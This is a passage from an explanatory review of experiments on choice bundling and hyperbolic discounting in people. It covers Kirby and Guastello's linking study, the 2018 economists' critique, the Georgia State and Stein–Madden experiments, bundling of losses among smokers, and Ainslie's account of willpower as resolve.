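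With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in non-smokers. Showing that smokers and non-smokers responded differently would also require a direct comparison of the two effects, not just a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other.

Even if the difference is real, it may have arisen because non-smokers discounted less steeply, not because they were bundling on their own. Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel had found in 1999 that heroin addicts discount delayed rewards at higher rates than people who don't use drugs, and the abstract of the Cape Town study describes a similar pattern for addicts in general. Linking reverses fewer choices when k is low, so it would have changed the choices of fewer non-smokers. Some non-smokers may also have preferred LL from the start, so linking could not have shifted them toward it.

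Kirby and Guastello had avoided that last problem by adjusting the pair to each student. Their result with ordinary students is therefore compatible with a null result in non-smokers, but it may hold only for choices adjusted in that way. The two studies hardly disagree about suggested linking with money, since the 2001 experiment had not established an effect either. They disagree more about imposed linking, which had worked for both money and pizza in 2001 and should have changed the choices of any non-smokers who only mildly preferred SS.

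## The economists' critique and the controlled tests since 2015

In 2018 Ainslie co-wrote a paper that rejected the experimental evidence for choice bundling in people, including his own. His co-authors were the economists Glenn Harrison, Morten Lau, Alexander Schuhr and Todd Swarthout and the philosopher of economics Don Ross. Ainslie and colleagues found flaws in both Kirby and Guastello's experiment and the Cape Town study of smokers, which Ainslie and Ross had helped to run, and judged them "sufficient to defeat any claim" that anyone had clearly observed bundling.

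The economists applied the standards of experimental economics, which require real payments, truthful instructions and questions that reward honest answers. Some of their objections damage the 2001 results far more than others.

### What each objection damages

Under imposed linking, a student chose between two series of five payments, so about five times as much money was at stake as in a single choice. Many studies have found a magnitude effect, in which people discount large amounts less steeply than small ones. Even a modest effect could explain a switch. The student with k = 0.05 prefers $7.70 today to $10 in a week, but she would prefer the $10 if her k fell below about 0.043. If thinking about $50 rather than $10 lowers her k that much, she will choose LL without adding up any discounted values.

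Kirby and Guastello acknowledged that they had not controlled for this, and it is the most serious objection to their imposed-linking result. It hardly weakens the comparison between suggested and free linking, because students in both conditions chose for one pair at a time and had the same money at stake.

The charge of deception concerns the later choices, which the experimenters announced but never collected. Economists avoid deceiving participants partly because people who expect tricks stop believing instructions. But the students in 2001 had already chosen by the time they could find out, so the deception can have affected their choices only if they suspected it. The missing data are a greater problem, because four more weeks of choices would have shown whether the first choice predicted the rest and whether students who waited once went on waiting.

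The suggested-linking instructions also presented the hypothesis as a fact, which may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see. This weakens the food result but does not affect the imposed-linking result. In his thesis, Schuhr takes a milder view of the wording. He does not accuse Kirby and Guastello of deliberate deception, but he objects that they told students something nobody had established and that "likely is not a fact". A fairer test would have included a control group that heard an equally pointed message without a prediction.

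Ainslie and colleagues complain that the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method gives people little reason to answer precisely, but this matters less. Careless answers would have led the experimenters to offer some students badly chosen pairs, and those students might then have switched for no good reason. Random assignment, however, protects the comparisons between conditions from this, as it does from wavering.

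The last objection is that Kirby and Guastello treated every extra dollar as equally valuable. Most people gain less from the tenth dollar than from the first, and ignoring this makes them look more impatient than they are. Suppose a student is indifferent between $7.70 today and $10 in a week. Her discount rate, k, is about 0.043 if value rises in proportion to the amount, but only about 0.020 if it rises with the square root of the amount. The correction matters for estimating discount rates, but it hardly affects the 2001 comparisons. The diminishing value of extra dollars reduces the advantage of the larger, later reward (LL) by the same proportion in every pair, so on its own it gives nobody a reason to switch when the pairs are joined.

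The critique does not mention the missing baseline, a group that would have faced the same pair again on its own. Ainslie and colleagues' own experiment did include people who made only single choices.

### The Georgia State experiment

The participants were undergraduates at Georgia State University. Each worked through ten screens of seven rows. The smaller payment was $10, $30, $60, $100 or $300, and the larger came 28 days after it, with interest at an annual rate between 5 and 500 per cent. A die roll then selected one row for payment. If the payments in that row were $100 or more, the student had a one-in-ten chance of receiving them. In the table, "forced" means imposed linking.

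| Treatment | Payment dates for SS and LL, in days from the session | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 0 and 28 | 35 |
| Single choice | 1 and 29 | 29 |
| Single choice | 35 and 63 | 35 |
| Free series of two | 0 and 28; 35 and 63 | 37 |
| Forced series of two | 0 and 28; 35 and 63 | 33 |
| Free series of three | 0 and 28; 35 and 63; 70 and 98 | 31 |
| Forced series of three | 0 and 28; 35 and 63; 70 and 98 | 30 |

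These seven treatments account for all 230 students in the reported sample. Ainslie and colleagues describe eight treatments, but the eighth, which used higher stakes, appears only in an appendix. They paid out $17,802 in total, or just over $71 per person, which works out to about 250 people, so the eighth treatment probably had another 20 or so students.

In the single-choice treatments, students generally took the larger, later payment more often when both payments were further away, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. In the free series, students could take the smaller, sooner payment in the pair that began that day and the larger, later one in the pair that began 35 days later, but their choices in the two pairs were almost identical on average.

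Ainslie and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which some choices come from exponential discounting and the rest from hyperbolic discounting. The estimated exponential share was 29.5 per cent for single choices and 73.7 per cent for series. The rise of 44.2 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 82 points. The share was about 24 points higher for series of three than for series of two. When the researchers replaced the hyperbolic curve with a quasi-hyperbolic one, they found a similar rise of 42.9 points.

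A larger exponential share means that choices were more consistent over time, not necessarily that students were more patient. Someone who always chooses the earlier of two payments a month apart, whether or not the earlier one is due today, is perfectly consistent but very impatient. The matching choices in the free series could have arisen because students became more patient about the near pair or less patient about the distant one.

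We cannot tell from the estimates which of these happened. Across all the treatments, the exponential discounters in the model had an annual rate of 64 per cent, while the hyperbolic ones had a rate of 576 per cent over a one-day wait. A shift from hyperbolic to exponential discounting would therefore tend to make students more patient over 28 days. But within each group the estimated rate was higher for series than for single choices, though neither increase was significant. The most direct test would compare how often students took LL in the first pair of a free series and in the same pair on its own, but Ainslie and colleagues do not report that comparison in their main results. The higher rates make the magnitude effect an unlikely explanation, since larger totals should have lowered them.

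A deeper problem is that students made all the choices in a series at one sitting. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.01 per day chooses between $100 now and $125 in 28 days, and also between $100 in 35 days and $125 in 63 days. In the first pair, the $125 is worth $97.66 to her today, so she takes the $100. In the second, the $100 is worth $74.07 and the $125 is worth $76.69, so she takes the $125. Her second choice is binding, so she can take the smaller reward now and still be sure of getting the larger one later, and self-prediction gives her no reason to choose the same way both times.

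If students did so anyway, there was probably another reason. They saw the same two sums twice in each row, and choosing the same option both times is an easy way to get through 70 rows. That would still be a real effect of presenting choices together, but it would have little to do with willpower. Ainslie and colleagues also ran each treatment in its own laboratory session, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a treatment from the characteristics of the group that attended that session.

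Ainslie and colleagues issued the study as a working paper in July 2018, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

### Holding the total constant

Stein and Madden addressed the magnitude objection directly. In October 2020 they recruited 252 American adults online and asked them to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later. The wait for the $1,000 started at three weeks and grew or shrank after each of five answers, ending near the longest wait the person would accept.

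The same people also chose between a smaller, earlier series of payments and a larger, later one, both with three payments or both with nine. The totals stayed at $500 and $1,000. With three payments, for example, the choice was between about $167 now, after one interval and after two, and about $333 after one, two and three intervals. Longer series therefore had smaller payments. People usually discount small amounts more steeply, so a magnitude effect on individual payments would have made them less likely to wait.

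People nevertheless accepted longer waits as the series grew. The table gives the average waits, calculated on a logarithmic scale, for the 222 people who passed the attention checks. The last column shows what the additive hyperbolic formula implies for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

| Payments per choice | Average wait accepted for each payment | Wait implied by the formula |
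|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days | |
| 3 | 443 days | 407 days |
| 9 | 715 days | 653 days |

The formula does well on average, considering that it predicts the effect of a series from single choices alone. It does much worse for individuals. When Stein and Madden calculated a separate prediction for each person, the errors for series of three had a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about seven. The average error did not differ significantly from zero, but their equivalence test did not show that it was small enough to ignore. The measure was coarse, with only 32 possible waits between an hour and 25 years, so some of the individual errors may come from the task rather than the formula.

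The totals in the three-year example show that quasi-hyperbolic discounting also predicts the bundling effect, so Stein and Madden's view that only hyperbolic and closely related curves predict it is too strong.

Stein and Madden show that imposed linking can make people wait longer even when the total stays the same. That makes the 2001 result more believable, although it cannot show how much of the original shift came from the larger sums. It provides no evidence about suggested linking, because one choice fixed every payment. Economists would also object that the money was imaginary, and Schuhr considers hypothetical rewards too weak a basis for credible evidence. The Georgia State students could win real money, but their totals grew with the length of the series. Neither experiment combined real payments, a constant total and later choices that people were free to make when the time came.

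### Losses, smokers and treatment

Many health decisions are choices between losses. A smoker can accept the discomfort of quitting now or risk a worse illness later. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, tested 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. About half chose between hypothetical gains and the rest between hypothetical losses.

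The same arithmetic applies to losses, except that people prefer the smaller discounted total. At k = 0.003 per day, losing $900 in a year feels like losing $429.59 today, so a person would choose that over losing $450 now. If each loss is split into three equal yearly parts, the series starting now feels like a loss of $268.62 and the series starting in a year feels like a loss of $307.25, so the person would choose the smaller losses that start now.

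Stein and colleagues first measured the delay at which $900 lost half its value for each smoker. They used that delay as the interval between payments, then found the immediate or earlier total that the smoker treated as equal to a later total of $900. Series of three and nine payments both raised the immediate or earlier total for gains and losses, and the effect was larger for losses.

The additive formula does not predict that difference between gains and losses. Because the researchers matched the intervals to each person's own discounting, the formula gives the same figures for everyone: $450 for a single payment, about $532 for three and about $614 for nine. To explain the difference, Stein and colleagues suggest that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, or that people dread a coming loss and want to get it over with. A series of nine losses gives people more to dread than a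 single loss.

The results also departed from the formula in that series of nine had no significantly larger effect than series of three. The measure may partly explain this, because average answers for a single payment were already above $540, which left less room for a series to raise them. About a fifth of the smokers also faced final payments beyond their life expectancy, but excluding these people did not change the main conclusions.

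Researchers have long been interested in bundling as a treatment. *A brief review of choice bundling* (2020) gives the example of replacing "should I smoke today?" with "should I smoke this month?" Doctors cannot schedule the benefits of quitting the way experimenters schedule a series of payments, so Stein and colleagues see more promise in prompting smokers to treat each cigarette as part of a pattern, which is closer to suggested linking. They knew of no clinical evaluation of that approach. Their experiment appears to be the latest on choice bundling in people, and no treatment trial or direct replication of suggested linking seems to have followed by late 2026.

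### Willpower as resolve

Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, separates two processes that other writers often conflate, suppression and resolve. In suppression, a person keeps her attention off a temptation or avoids weighing it up again. This takes continuous effort and can fail as soon as she reconsiders. Resolve, his term for willpower based on self-prediction, can survive reconsideration. Ainslie argues that reliable resolve comes to feel like an effortless habit. That is plausible, but it makes resolve hard to detect, because a person who refuses a cigarette without effort may not want one.

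As evidence, he notes that when people trying to control their drinking, eating or smoking give in after a period of success, their confidence that they can resist the next temptation drops suddenly. This supports the idea that a lapse affects later choices by changing what a person believes about herself. He also mentions a report that people became more patient when experimenters led them to see a laboratory temptation as a test of willpower. But that description, like the sentence used in 2001, makes it fairly clear which choice would be admirable. On bundling itself, he cites the 2001 and Cape Town experiments and says only that their results, with short series and small rewards, "have not been dramatic", which is much milder than the judgment he had signed three years earlier.

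The journal published the article with commentaries from several disciplines. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) counts 26 commentators and sees no apparent disagreement that people discount future rewards hyperbolically. In 2018, however, he and his co-authors had written that people may often discount money exponentially.

One of them, Don Ross, wrote a commentary titled *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021). He argues that Ainslie gives too much weight to discounting as the problem that willpower has to solve. Outside the laboratory, later rewards are usually also less certain, and Ross thinks much of human self-control consists of learned ways of handling uncertainty.

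A student who takes $7.70 today may doubt that the experimenters will pay her $10 next week. If she thinks each week of waiting adds the same risk of never being paid, her doubts work like exponential discounting, and imposed linking gives her no reason to switch. If she instead thinks that only cash in hand is certain and that all later payments are equally doubtful, her values follow the quasi-hyperbolic pattern, and linking the choices in a series can lead her to choose LL. Some of the students who switched in 2001 could therefore have been wary of the experimenters rather than impulsive.

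Bulley and Schacter, two psychologists who also commented on the article, find Ainslie's account of self-prediction too vague about mental processes and ask for mechanisms that researchers can test. The theory is harder to refute because Ainslie allows that a person may experience what is at stake as self-esteem or good character, without consciously forecasting anything. An experimenter could still ask students, before and after they hear the suggestion, how likely they would be to wait in later weeks if they waited today, and how likely if they did not. If students switched to LL when the gap between those two answers was much smaller than their own discounting requires, self-prediction would be a poor explanation for the switch.
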